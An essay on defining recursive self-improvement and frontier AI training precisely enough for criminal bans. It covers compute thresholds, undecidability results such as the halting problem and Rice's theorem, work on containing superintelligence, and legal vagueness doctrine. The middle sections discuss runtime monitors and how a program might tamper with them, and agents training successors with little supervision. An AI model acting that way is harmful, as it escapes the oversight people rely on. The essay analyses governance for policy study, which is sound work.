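# Can a dangerous class of computation be defined precisely enough to prohibit?

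## What a definition must do before it can support a ban

A legal ban on a class of computation forbids people from running certain programs, or from running them above a certain scale, whatever they do with the results. Governments have controlled the sale of powerful computers for decades. Rules about what computer owners may compute are newer, and current proposals mostly concern artificial intelligence. Their usual targets are "frontier training", or training a general-purpose model at or near the largest scale of its day, and "recursive self-improvement" (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones.

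California legislators introduced bills to restrict recursive self-improvement (RSI) in December 2026. One would cap the share of computing power that the largest AI companies may devote to RSI, according to The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Another would temporarily halt it, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Representative Ro Khanna has proposed a federal ban, with criminal penalties, that would last until federal safeguards exist, according to Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026).

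Somebody therefore has to define RSI. California's government tried in November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes a scenario where an AI model "can design its own successor without human input". Engineers will want to know whether a manager's approval of the budget counts as input, and prosecutors will want to know how to prove that there was none.

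Legislators can sometimes regulate AI without defining it. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia et al., 2026), a handbook of legal definitions for legislative staff, includes a chapter on when not to define AI at all. Discrimination, deception and unsafe products are all older than machine learning, so a law can forbid them whatever technology is involved. That works well enough where a court can act after the harm and still compensate the victim or deter the next offender. Supporters of limits on RSI fear that people will lose control of how AI develops, and a court may be able to do little after that. They want to stop the computation beforehand, so they need a law that defines the computation itself.

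### Programs, training and operations

A program is a list of instructions for a computer. A computation is what happens when a particular machine carries out a program on particular data. A program can sit on a disk for years without harming anybody. When it is run, it can produce a harmless computation with one set of data and a dangerous one with another.

A modern AI model consists mainly of numbers called weights, often many billions of them. During training, a program feeds the model examples, measures how far its output is from the target, and adjusts the weights in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this until the developer stops it. During inference, the weights stay fixed, and the model combines them with an input through multiplication and addition to produce an output, such as the next word of an answer. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run inference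 or train the model further without paying for the original training again.

Training and inference both consist almost entirely of multiplication and addition. A single multiplication or addition of numbers that may have fractional parts is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Developers state the size of a training run as a total number of FLOP, and a very large run might take 10²⁶. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 3,200 years to finish such a run, while 10,000 of these chips running continuously would need 116 days. Chip makers advertise operations per second, which is a speed, so a drafter has to say whether a rule limits the speed or the total.

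Automated AI research, meaning AI systems doing work that improves AI systems with any degree of human direction, involves both inference and training. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* describes agents that write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. The agents' work is inference, and training produces the new model, with code, data and many decisions in between. RSI is therefore a relation among many computations, which may be spread over months and several buildings, and each may look ordinary on its own.

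### Three ways to describe a computation

A drafter can describe a computation by what it does. The governor's sentence, for example, depends on whether a model designs its successor. Computer scientists call this a behavioural property because it concerns what a program computes, regardless of how its code is written. Such descriptions capture the danger most directly but are the hardest to check, partly because computability theory sets limits on what any procedure can establish about the behaviour of programs in general.

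A rule can instead refer to the resources a computation uses, for example by covering every training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. Operations, time, memory and electrical power are all resource properties, and a meter or a log can record them. The operation count is a proxy, a measurable quantity that the rule uses in place of the danger it is meant to prevent. The EU's Digital Services Act also uses a proxy. It identifies "very large" online platforms by a threshold of 45 million users a month, as Cavello and colleagues note, because users are easier to count than influence.

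The remaining option is to define the class by who runs the computation and for what purpose. State Senator Josh Becker said his California bill would apply to the five laboratories moving fastest, The San Francisco Focal reported, though he did not name them. Drug law already makes this kind of distinction, since a pharmacist may legally hold pills that a drug dealer may not. Investigators can also rely on familiar evidence, such as contracts and emails. But much AI work is dual use, and examining the work itself does not show whether its use is permitted or dangerous. A list of developers may also omit the next dangerous one.

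Actual bills combine the three kinds of criteria. Becker's bill uses a behaviour (building more capable successors), a resource (a share of computing power) and a set of companies. Cavello and colleagues find similar combinations in AI law generally, where accompanying terms such as "developer" or "high-risk system" often determine who must comply more than the definition of AI does.

### Four tests

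Whichever description a drafter chooses, four questions show whether it can carry a prohibition.

1. Foresight: can a developer know in advance whether the rule covers a planned run?
2. Inspection: can an inspector decide the matter from the evidence available?
3. Fit: does the definition cover the danger without catching much else?
4. Durability: does the definition still work after people adapt to it?

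The closest published parallel is Schuett's *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019), which judges definitions of AI by whether they include too much or too little, and by how precise, understandable, practicable and flexible they are. Schuett found existing definitions highly over-inclusive and vague, and thought it debatable whether people could understand or apply them.

A ban can change what people do only if they can tell beforehand what it forbids. Criminal courts also require this, for their own reasons. A definition can include exact figures and still fail to give that notice. SB 53, California's transparency law for frontier AI, defines "catastrophic risk" using two figures. According to a California State Assembly committee's analysis of the bill, the term means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring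 more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain listed kinds. An investigator can count the casualties and losses after a disaster, but a developer has nothing to count before a training run. That is tolerable when the term is only used to determine which risks companies must assess and disclose. If it were used to define a forbidden computation, developers would have to guess whether a planned training run was legal.

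A definition must also work for an inspector, who knows less than the developer and usually arrives later. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, a 2026 paper on where the legal boundary of an AI system should fall, recommends that every element of a legal definition correspond to something observable or documentable, so that authorities can apply it without deep technical expertise. If a rule forbids "training intended to produce a system that will do AI research", the developer knows whether it has that intention, but the inspector has to infer it. If the rule instead forbids "training that yields a model able to do AI research", the inspector can test the finished model, but the developer may not know when the run begins whether the model will have that ability.

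A definition can stop working over time because people deliberately adjust to it, or because technology changes for unrelated reasons. When England taxed houses by the number of their windows, as a proxy for the owner's wealth, owners bricked up windows and stayed as rich as before. Cavello and colleagues recall that early US telecommunications law was written for voice calls over dedicated circuits, and regulators then struggled to classify networks that sent data in packets. After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, revised its definition of an AI system to make sure that it covered models that generate text and images. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a US bill that covers automated decisions by their effect on people, needed no such revision.

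Repairing a definition has become harder in the United States. In its 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, the Supreme Court ended federal courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The wording Congress enacts therefore matters more, though Congress can still explicitly authorize an agency to revise a threshold.

The tests conflict with one another. Flexibility was the only one of Schuett's requirements that existing AI definitions clearly met, probably because they were vague. A vague phrase can cover cases its drafters never imagined, but it also leaves developers unsure whether it covers their work now. A threshold set at a fixed number of operations is clear when enacted but becomes a little more outdated each year.

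### Catching too much and missing too much

A definition is over-inclusive when it catches harmless cases and under-inclusive when it misses harmful ones. Many definitions do both. The ten computations below are invented, as are the labels marking four of them as dangerous. Rule A covers any computation of more than 10²⁵ operations. Rule B covers any computation that trains a machine-learning model, including further training of an existing one.

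| Computation | Operations | Dangerous? | Rule A covers it? | Rule B covers it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company trains the largest general-purpose model yet | 3 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI agents train their own successor, almost unsupervised | 5 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A gang retrains a published model to attack power grids | 10²¹ | Yes | No | Yes |
| A laboratory trains a small model to design pathogens | 10²² | Yes | No | Yes |
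| A research centre simulates a century of climate | 2 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes | No |
| A company runs a public chatbot for a month | 6 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes | No |
| A bank trains a fraud filter | 10¹⁷ | No | No | Yes |
| A hospital trains a model to read scans | 10¹⁹ | No | No | Yes |
| A student trains a toy language model | 10¹⁸ | No | No | Yes |
| An employer runs the monthly payroll | 10⁹ | No | No | No |

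Rule A misses two of the four dangerous computations and covers two of the six harmless ones. Rule B covers all four dangerous computations and three harmless ones. If a drafter combines the rules so that a computation must meet both conditions, the result excludes all six harmless cases but still misses the gang and the pathogen laboratory. If either condition is enough, the combined rule covers all four dangerous cases and every harmless one except the payroll. In any definition, adding a condition with "or" can only enlarge the set of cases covered, while adding one with "and" can only shrink it and so cannot restore a dangerous case that another condition excludes.

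The table makes the drafter's task look easier than it is in two ways. First, it has a column that says which computations are dangerous. In practice people disagree about which ones are, and often nobody can tell until the computation has finished. Second, four in ten of the table's cases are dangerous. Banks and hospitals train a great many small models for every run that threatens anyone, so the real ratio of harmless to dangerous cases under Rule B would be far higher than the table's three to four.

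A serious legislative draft has been over-inclusive on that scale. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI regulation defined an AI system as software that was developed with any of a list of techniques and could generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* (2021) objected that this definition covered almost all existing and future software. The EU later adopted wording aligned with the OECD's.

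A ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI) could easily be too broad or too narrow. AI agents already write code for the companies that build them, so a ban on any AI contribution to AI development would prohibit much of the industry's ordinary work, while a ban limited to development with no human involvement might prohibit nothing. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson therefore asks how to distinguish RSI from routine AI development.

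### Bans, licences and reporting duties

How much error is acceptable in a definition depends on what happens to the people it catches. Let *h* be the damage from catching one harmless computation and *d* the damage from missing one dangerous one. In the table, Rule B causes 3*h* of damage, and the rule that requires both conditions causes 2*d*. Rule B, the broad rule, is better whenever *h* is less than two-thirds of *d*.

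Under a reporting duty, *h* is small, perhaps a few days of paperwork for the hospital, so the broad rule is clearly better unless the reports are worthless. Under a licence, *h* includes fees and delay, but an official reviews each case and can approve the hospital, so the definition only has to make the right people apply. The vagueness may, however, move into the criteria for granting the licence. Under a ban, the hospital loses its scan reader. If the penalties are criminal, *h* also includes the risk of punishing somebody who misread the definition, and the loss of lawful work that cautious people abandon because it is too close to what is banned.

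A ban need not always be narrow, because *d* changes as well. Missing a dangerous run does more damage under a ban, which is meant to prevent the harm itself, than under a reporting duty, which only provides a warning. Anyone who takes literally the phrase "civilizational extinction risk", from the headline on Khanna's proposal, will set *d* so high that even a crude ban seems justified. Someone who thinks the danger is remote will mostly notice the harmless work the ban stops, such as hospital projects. Better drafting cannot settle their disagreement about the size of the risk, but it can reduce the number of harmless cases the ban catches.

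Some proposals fall between the categories. California's Legislative Analyst's Office describes a ballot initiative under which companies would notify a commission of planned expansions in AI capability, and the commission could delay an expansion in limited circumstances. Companies would not routinely need the commission's permission, so under a loose definition of "expansion" most would only have to file a notice. But fines for certain violations could reach 20 per cent of a company's revenue from California, and a company facing that sum will want "expansion" defined about as tightly as a ban would require.

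A definition written for one kind of rule can also cause problems when it is reused in another. The US defence authorisation act of 2018 lists five descriptions of artificial intelligence, including any artificial system that can learn from experience and improve when exposed to data. The Department of Defense needed a shared term for planning and budgets, where breadth did little harm. Cavello and colleagues found that drafters often copy such definitions whole into laws with different aims. Wording once used to settle which office managed a project can then be used to determine who has committed an offence.

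A reporting requirement can apply broadly, but it must define precisely what has to be reported. Becker's bill would require monthly figures on how much computing power goes to safety work and how much to advancing capabilities, according to The San Francisco Focal. Plenty of research does both, so unless the rule says how to divide it, two companies doing identical work could publish very different figures.

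## Choose a property that can be decided

An inspector enforcing a ban has to decide from the evidence whether a computation is prohibited. The inspector can improvise for one suspicious run, but policing an industry requires a test that officials or their software can apply to every program. Computer scientists call a question decidable if one procedure can answer it correctly, in finite time, for every case. An example is the question of whether a whole number is even. A mathematician proved before electronic computers existed that some basic questions about programs are undecidable.

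### The halting problem

One of the simplest questions about a program is whether it will eventually finish, or halt, on a given input. There is no program that, given the text of any program P and any input x, always finishes and correctly reports whether P halts on x. This result goes back to a 1936 paper by Alan Turing.

Running P and waiting can show that it halts, but not that it never will, because a program still going after a year might finish the next day. Even short programs can be hard to predict. A few lines of code can test the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stop at the first that is not the sum of two primes. Predicting whether that program halts would require settling Goldbach's conjecture, which has been unresolved since 1742.

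The proof starts by supposing that somebody has written a perfect halting checker, H. A programmer could then use H inside a new program, D, which takes the text of a program as its input and works in two steps:

1. Run H to find out whether the given program halts when its input is its own text.
2. If H reports that it halts, loop forever. If H reports that it runs forever, stop.

When D is given its own text, it loops forever if H reports that it halts, and halts if H reports that it runs forever. H is wrong about D in either case, so a perfect H cannot exist. The argument doesn't depend on the speed of the computer or the skill of the programmer, so better hardware and better AI cannot overturn it.

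### Rice's theorem

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that Turing's result about endless loops extends to nearly everything else that programs do. Rice's theorem concerns properties of the function a program computes, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. If at least one program has such a property and at least one lacks it, no procedure can decide, for every program, whether that program has it.

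Suppose that a checker, C, does decide some property of this kind, such as "outputs the word *attack* for at least one input". A program that loops forever on every input never outputs anything, so it lacks the property. (For a property that the looping program has, the same argument works with the opposite property.) Let Q be a program that has it. To find out whether some program P halts on input x, a programmer builds a new program, N, which takes any input y and does this:

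1. Run P on x and ignore the result.
2. Run Q on y.

If P halts on x, N reaches the second step and gives the same outputs as Q, so N has the property. If P runs forever on x, N never outputs anything, so it lacks the property. Applying C to N would therefore show whether P halts on x. That would solve the halting problem, so C cannot exist.

The theorem's exact wording matters to a drafter because it covers only properties of the function a program computes. "Has more than a thousand lines" is true of some programs and false of others, yet anyone can decide it by counting lines. The theorem doesn't cover this property because it describes how a program is written, and two programs of different lengths can compute the same function.

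### Viruses and harm

Fred Cohen (1984) argued in *Cure of Computer Viruses* that no program can detect viruses perfectly. He considered a virus to be a program that modifies other programs to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. If there were a perfect detector, somebody could write a program that runs the detector on its own text and infects other programs only if the detector reports that it is not a virus. The detector would be wrong about this program whichever answer it gave.

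Cohen then asked whether watching what programs do would work better than reading them, and found a different problem, which lay in the definition of a virus. A compiler, which translates code written by people into instructions for a machine, counts as a virus under Cohen's definition when it compiles a new version of itself, although programmers have good reasons to do this. Even a perfect detector would flag such a compiler, so better detection cannot solve the problem.

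Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied Turing's reasoning to a question closer to AI law: will running a program harm people? They imagine a function, Harm, that takes any program and its input and always reports correctly whether the run would harm anyone. A second function would block the run whenever Harm returned "true". Their proof that Harm cannot exist turns it into a solution to the halting problem:

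1. Take any program T and any input I. Somebody wants to know whether T halts on I.
2. Write a program called HaltHarm, which runs T on I in isolation from the outside world and then carries out an action that harms people.
3. The isolated run of T harms nobody. HaltHarm therefore harms people only if it reaches the harmful action, which happens exactly when T halts on I.
4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. It returns "true" exactly when T halts on I.
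5. Harm would thus decide the halting problem for every T and every I, which is impossible.

Alfonseca and colleagues stipulate that the action in HaltHarm is harmful, so they do not need to settle what counts as harm, the question that would occupy a legislature. The problem is still undecidable because no procedure can tell in general whether a program will reach the harmful line. Even a perfect definition of harm would not make it decidable.

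*Superintelligence cannot be contained* then moves from programs in general to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best human minds. It assumes that such a machine must be able to run any program, so containing it would require a checker for all programs. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), accepts the theorem but disputes the conclusion. It points out that engineers study particular programs, and that a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is quite predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. The response adds that engineers could design an AI that does not run arbitrary programs.

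The general point is right, but the last suggestion is out of date. AI agents now routinely write and run code, so a drafter cannot assume that a machine will run only code its designers foresaw. But the agents' operators can limit how long each piece of code runs, which ensures that every program stops.

A question can be undecidable only if it covers infinitely many cases. For any single program, "does it ever harm anyone?" has one answer, and people may well be able to find it. Researchers still draw large conclusions from the undecidability theorems. For example, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, published in April 2026, uses the halting problem to argue that sufficiently powerful AI will be unpredictable.

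### Refusing what nobody has proved safe

All these proofs rule out a checker that always answers and is never wrong. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) gives a version for advanced AI, in which no algorithm can certify safe behaviour "infallibly, completely, and tractably". Roughly, no certifier can reject every unsafe system, approve every safe one and also finish in a reasonable time. Limiting the question to finite hardware does not help if the certifier must handle hardware of every size.

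Regulators can have a checker refuse every system it cannot prove safe, if they accept that it will refuse some safe systems too. Java compilers already do this on a small scale. They refuse a program unless they can confirm that it gives each variable a value before using it, so they refuse some programs that always do. The programmer then rearranges a few lines and tries again. Under a criminal ban, the same policy would make harmless work illegal until its developers found a version that the checker could approve, and some never would.

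Proof-carrying code leaves the hardest part of verification, writing the proof, to the developer. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, designed it for the kernel, the core of an operating system, which sometimes has to run code from strangers. The kernel has a published safety policy, which might state what memory a program may read or change. The developer supplies the program with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The kernel checks each step of the proof, which is quick and mechanical, and if the proof is valid, runs the program without having to trust the developer.

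Rice's theorem still holds, so no method can find a proof for every safe program, but the kernel does not have to find one. People originally had to write the proofs by hand, but by 2000 compilers could produce them automatically for certain policies, as the computer scientist Fred Schneider noted in *Enforceable Security Policies*. A legislature could similarly license only developers who supply a proof. Somebody would first have to define the policy formally, which is feasible for memory access but much harder for "does not help to design a more capable model".

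In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) want developers to build AI systems in a way that guarantees a desired property. They assume that developers already have a "judge", a function that takes an input and an output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. No procedure can decide for every AI model whether all its outputs would pass. They therefore propose starting from a finite set of components already proved to have the desired property, and combining them only in ways that preserve it. Engineers could build infinitely many systems this way, all of them proved to have the property.

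The property they care most about is halting. A standard neural network always halts, because it performs a fixed number of simple steps for each input. If the input is L bits long, the question is decidable, because a checker can run the network on all 2ᴸ possible inputs and apply the judge to each output. But this check is infeasible even for short inputs. At eight bits a character, a message of 40 characters has about 2 × 10⁹⁶ possible values, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

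Melo and colleagues suggest an arrangement that takes less computation: the judge runs on each output, and the system substitutes an approved stock answer whenever the judge returns "false". This works for one answer at a time. The earlier preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), explains how easily the guarantee can be lost. A language model produces text until it produces an end marker, which might never come, so operators set a maximum length. An agent calls the model repeatedly in a loop, which also needs a limit. A step counter can supply one, but a judge that approves single outputs doesn't guarantee anything about what an agent does with a thousand of them. Recursive self-improvement would involve a long sequence of such outputs.

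The word "resolve" in the published title therefore overstates the result. The preprint acknowledges that halting makes alignment a question a checker could in principle answer, but that the checker may still find the system misaligned.

### Decidable but slow

Turing's theorem doesn't rule out deciding whether a real computer will halt, because its memory is finite, but the check can take too long to be practical. A machine with M bits of memory has 2ᴹ possible states. If it receives no outside input, it must either halt within that many steps or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever, so running it for 2ᴹ steps always shows whether it halts. For a machine with one kilobyte of memory, that number of steps has almost 2,500 digits. Melo and colleagues want a system's design to guarantee that it halts within something like 2⁸⁰ steps, or about 10²⁴.

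Other bounded questions are less extreme. In 2003 Diomidis Spinellis studied the detection of a known virus of limited length on a known type of machine. If the virus never changes, a detector can search a program for its text in at most as many steps as the combined length of the program and the virus. Spinellis considered the case where the virus rewrites itself as it spreads.

The proof connects detection to satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a formula that joins true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not" is true for at least one setting of those variables. Spinellis imagines a virus that carries such a formula. Each generation tries one setting and passes on a record of whether any setting has worked so far. A detector that could reliably determine whether a program marked "worked" descends from the original virus would also show whether the formula has a solution.

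Satisfiability belongs to NP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. It is also NP-complete, so a quick method for solving it would yield a quick method for every problem in NP. No one knows whether such a method exists, and this open question is called P versus NP. Spinellis concludes that reliable detection of these viruses is also NP-complete.

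Tolerating a few false positives removes the difficulty. A detector that flagged every program with the general form of Spinellis's virus, including some that no actual infection would produce, would run in time proportional to the program's length. Spinellis thought users would probably accept the errors because harmless programs rarely match the pattern of a known virus.

Until October 2026, many computer scientists assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which is stronger than P ≠ NP. It states that the hardest cases of 3-SAT, a restricted form of satisfiability, take time that grows at least as fast as 2ᶜⁿ, where n is the number of variables and c is some positive constant. An OpenAI model refuted it, and *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) gives a short explanation. According to Aaronson (2026), the new algorithm's running time grows roughly as exp(n/√log n),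 which is more slowly than 2ᶜⁿ for any positive c but much faster than any fixed power of n.

This changes little for a drafter. Proofs of NP-completeness do not rely on ETH, so Spinellis's result stands. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, pointed out that the refutation also does not show that P equals NP. But proofs that assumed ETH to show that a task must take exponential time no longer support that conclusion. The refutation has had no practical effect so far. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is just an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input that large.

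A rule based on the belief that some check will always be too slow relies on a conjecture, and one widely trusted conjecture of this type has just turned out to be false. Turing's and Rice's theorems don't depend on any such assumption.

### Stopping a run in progress

Officials can also let a program start, watch it, and stop it if it is about to break a rule. Schneider worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it sees only the steps a program takes and can do nothing except end the run. Such a rule has to meet three conditions:

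1. Each run complies or fails to comply on its own, whatever the program might have done in other runs.
2. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can put it right.
3. Every breach shows up after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call these rules safety properties, which here means only that some specified bad thing never happens. In one of Schneider's examples, a program may not send a message after it has read a file. The monitor only has to remember whether the program has read a file. No procedure can predict for every program whether it will ever break this rule, by the same argument as for HaltHarm, but the monitor can wait until the program is about to send the forbidden message and stop it then.

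No such monitor can enforce certain other rules. It cannot guarantee that a customer who has paid will eventually get the service, because at every moment the service might still arrive. It also cannot exactly enforce a ban on leaking secrets, because whether an output gives a secret away depends on what the program would have output if the secret had been different, and the monitor sees only one run. It can enforce a stricter rule instead, but that would also stop some runs that leak nothing, or in the extreme case every run.

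Schneider argues that a monitor cannot enforce a rule that nobody waits more than 60 seconds for a resource, because time keeps passing after the monitor stops the program. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it, since a stopped program takes no more steps. A cap on operations is enforceable for the same reason.

A cap on a share of computing power, like the one in Becker's California bill, fits less well. If the law measured the share over a month, a company could devote most of its computing to self-improvement in the first week and still finish the month under the limit, so a monitor that intervened that week might be stopping lawful work. Drafters could avoid this by measuring the share against a total fixed in advance, such as the company's installed capacity.

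Schneider's results also assume that the monitor can stop the program, that the program cannot tamper with the monitor, and that the monitor detects every relevant event. A large program may have many ways to send a message, some obscure, and the rule works only if the definition of "send" includes them all. A count of operations fails in the same way if it omits some of the chips.

### Counting operations and judging improvement

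Whether a program used more than N operations is a resource property, so Rice's theorem does not apply to it. The theorem covers only properties of the function a program computes, and two programs can compute the same function with very different numbers of operations. One program might add the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 with 999 additions. Another might multiply 1,000 by 1,001 and divide by 2, which takes two operations. Both give 500,500, but a limit of 100 operations would prohibit only the first.

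An inspector can determine whether a run exceeds N operations by counting them. After the run, a reliable log gives the total. Before the run, the inspector could execute a copy for N operations and see whether it needs more, which always produces an answer, even for a program that would never halt. This trial could take as much computation as the run itself, but it is usually unnecessary for AI training because developers choose the model size and amount of data beforehand and can estimate the total from those.

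The rule needs to specify a number of operations, because some questions about how many operations a program uses are undecidable. Two examples are whether a program ever stops and whether its running time grows no faster than the square of the length of its input. A compute threshold avoids both problems because it sets a fixed limit for a particular run, but it doesn't take into account what the computation is for.

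Whether a program "improves itself" is much harder to decide, because an inspector would have to compare the new program's behaviour with the old one's. Cohen showed that no procedure can decide in general whether two versions of a virus are equivalent. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every new program whether it does at least as well as the old one on every input. Inspectors can decide which of two models does better on a fixed list of tasks with a time limit for each, but performance on that list is only a proxy for improvement.

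The word "itself" is also a problem. A compiler that compiles a faster version of itself has literally improved itself, and nobody proposes to ban that. An AI model that writes the training code for its successor has not changed itself, because its weights stay the same and the successor is a separate file.

Whether a program fits a definition also often depends on things outside the program. Spinellis quotes an extreme theoretical case from Cohen's later work, in which any finite string of symbols is a virus on some machine, and some machines have no viruses at all. Whether California's phrase "without human input" applies depends on what the company's staff did, which nobody can learn by analysing code.

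Courts routinely decide facts of this kind. To determine whether one model designed another, a judge needs logs, emails and witnesses, and a rule about who has to prove what. Undecidability rules out an automatic checker that works for every program, but a judge doesn't need one to decide a single case. However, a trial takes place after the run, and the developer needs to know beforehand whether the run is allowed.

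## Choose a form of rule that a court can apply

Juries regularly decide whether somebody drove dangerously or used unreasonable force, and two juries may reach different verdicts on the same facts. But constitutional law limits how much a legislature can leave people to guess about what is illegal. This matters here because some proposed penalties are severe. A US bill to ban superintelligence would send violators to prison for up to 20 years, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026).

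### How vague is too vague

US courts strike down a criminal law as "void for vagueness" if it fails to give ordinary people fair notice of what it punishes, or if its standards are so loose that they invite arbitrary enforcement. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Johnson v. United States* (2015) that both requirements come from the Fifth Amendment, which bars the federal government from taking anyone's life, liberty or property without due process of law. A vague ban on computation would leave developers unable to tell whether a planned run is legal and would let officials prosecute whichever company is out of favour.

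Samuel Johnson pleaded guilty to possessing a gun as a convicted felon, which normally carried up to ten years in prison. The minimum rose to 15 years for anyone with three earlier convictions for a "violent felony". That term covered burglary, arson, extortion, crimes involving explosives, and any crime that "otherwise involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury". Prosecutors said one of Johnson's earlier crimes, possessing a short-barrelled shotgun, fell under the last clause.

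Precedent required judges to imagine the "ordinary case" of the crime and estimate how risky it was, rather than ask what Johnson had done with the shotgun. But nobody knew how to decide what an ordinary case looked like. A typical attempted burglary might end in a fight, or the burglar might run away when somebody shouted from a window. Nobody knew how much risk was enough, either. The Court thought that each uncertainty might be tolerable alone, but that together they left judges guessing. It had tried to interpret the clause in four cases since 2007, and it took its failure to find a workable test as evidence that none existed.

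The government replied that some crimes were obviously risky enough. The Court answered that a few clear cases do not save a vague law. In 1921 it had struck down a ban on "unjust or unreasonable" grocery prices, even though anyone would call a thousand dollars for a pound of sugar unreasonable. So a legislature that banned "dangerous AI training" could not defend the phrase by describing one training run that everyone would consider dangerous.

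The Court did not object to phrases like "substantial risk" as long as juries apply them to what a defendant actually did. A training run is real conduct, so a ban on runs that pose "a substantial risk of catastrophe" would avoid the fault in *Johnson*, though it might have a similar one. Jurors know roads well enough to judge the risk of driving past a school at 100 miles an hour. They have no comparable experience of AI models escaping human control, so they would have to rely on experts' accounts of what a model might have gone on to do. It is hard to predict how a court would rule, and the justices disagreed in *Johnson*. Samuel Alito and Anthony Kennedy thought the clause clear enough, and Clarence Thomas questioned whether the vagueness doctrine has a sound constitutional basis.

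AI companies already use the vagueness doctrine. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law, and found the record too undeveloped to conclude that the vagueness argument would probably succeed, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). xAI also sued over Colorado's AI Act, partly because the act left the state attorney general to settle key terms later, according to Mondaq's *xAI sues to enjoin Colorado's AI Act before June 30 effective date*. The two sides agreed to postpone that dispute, and Colorado has since enacted a replacement, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked*. Neither law carries a 20-year prison sentence, and courts generally expect more precision from a law that does.

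### What the defendant has to know

Chemists can evade a drug ban by altering a banned molecule slightly so that it no longer matches anything on the list. In 1986 Congress passed the Analogue Act, which treats a substance meant for human consumption as a listed drug if it is "substantially similar" to one. In practice, prosecutors prove that the substance has a similar chemical structure and that it has a similar effect, or that the seller claims or intends it to. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (2015), in its brief for *McFadden v. United States*, complained that appeal courts used markedly different tests of structural similarity and that scientists had not agreed on one.

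Stephen McFadden supplied a video shop in Virginia with "bath salts", powders with effects like those of cocaine and methamphetamine. Some were labelled as not for human consumption, or as containing no analogues of certain listed drugs. McFadden argued that he had not known the law covered his products. Jurors convicted him after the trial judge told them they need only find that he had knowingly distributed a substance with these effects and had meant people to consume it.

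The Supreme Court sent the case back in 2015 because the jury should have had to consider what McFadden knew. According to FindLaw's text of the opinion, prosecutors can prove the necessary knowledge in either of two ways:

1. The defendant knew that federal drug law controlled the substance, even without knowing which substance it was.
2. The defendant knew which substance it was, including the features that make it an analogue, even without having heard of the Analogue Act.

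Neither route makes "substantially similar" more exact. The requirement instead protects people who cross an unclear line by mistake, and it gives prosecutors fewer people to choose from. The Court said that requirements of this kind ease concerns about vagueness, but only as a fallback argument, since it had already found the statute unambiguous. Chief Justice John Roberts doubted that the second route was fair. Two common cough suppressants, dextromethorphan and hydrocodone, are also recreational drugs, and Roberts invited readers to say which one is a controlled substance. (It is hydrocodone.)

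A similar law for AI might forbid training a model with abilities "substantially similar" to those of models on an official list. Prosecutors would look for test results, internal forecasts and sales presentations that showed what the developer knew. They could also use the indirect evidence that courts accept in drug cases, such as concealment and evasiveness towards investigators. A label saying "for research only" would do little to protect a developer, just as "not for human consumption" did little to protect McFadden.

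Developers learn what a model can do mostly after training it, so a developer who honestly expected a weaker model would be innocent under this law, however dangerous the result. Others might avoid running tests in the hope of being innocent too. US courts generally treat deliberate avoidance of a fact as knowledge of it, but a statute could address this more directly by requiring tests at fixed points during training. If AI agents plan and launch experiments themselves, there may also be no employee who knew about a particular run. A ban on unsupervised AI research would then be hardest to enforce where supervision was weakest. Legislators could make it an offence to start such work unless a named person has approved it.

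### Lists, numbers and standards

Apart from requiring knowledge, a drafter has to choose the form of the prohibition itself. Four forms are common.

| Form | Foresight | Inspection | Fit | Durability | Evidence of the defendant's state of mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of named items | Good: look it up | Easy once the item is identified | Misses whatever is not on the list | Poor without constant additions | Knew what the item was |
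| Numerical line | Good if the total is predictable | Easy with reliable records | Only as good as the proxy | Declines as technology improves | Plans and budgets that show the expected total |
| Standard, such as "reasonable" | Poor until courts have decided some cases | Needs experts and judgement | Potentially close | Good | Ignored warnings, or departures from normal practice |
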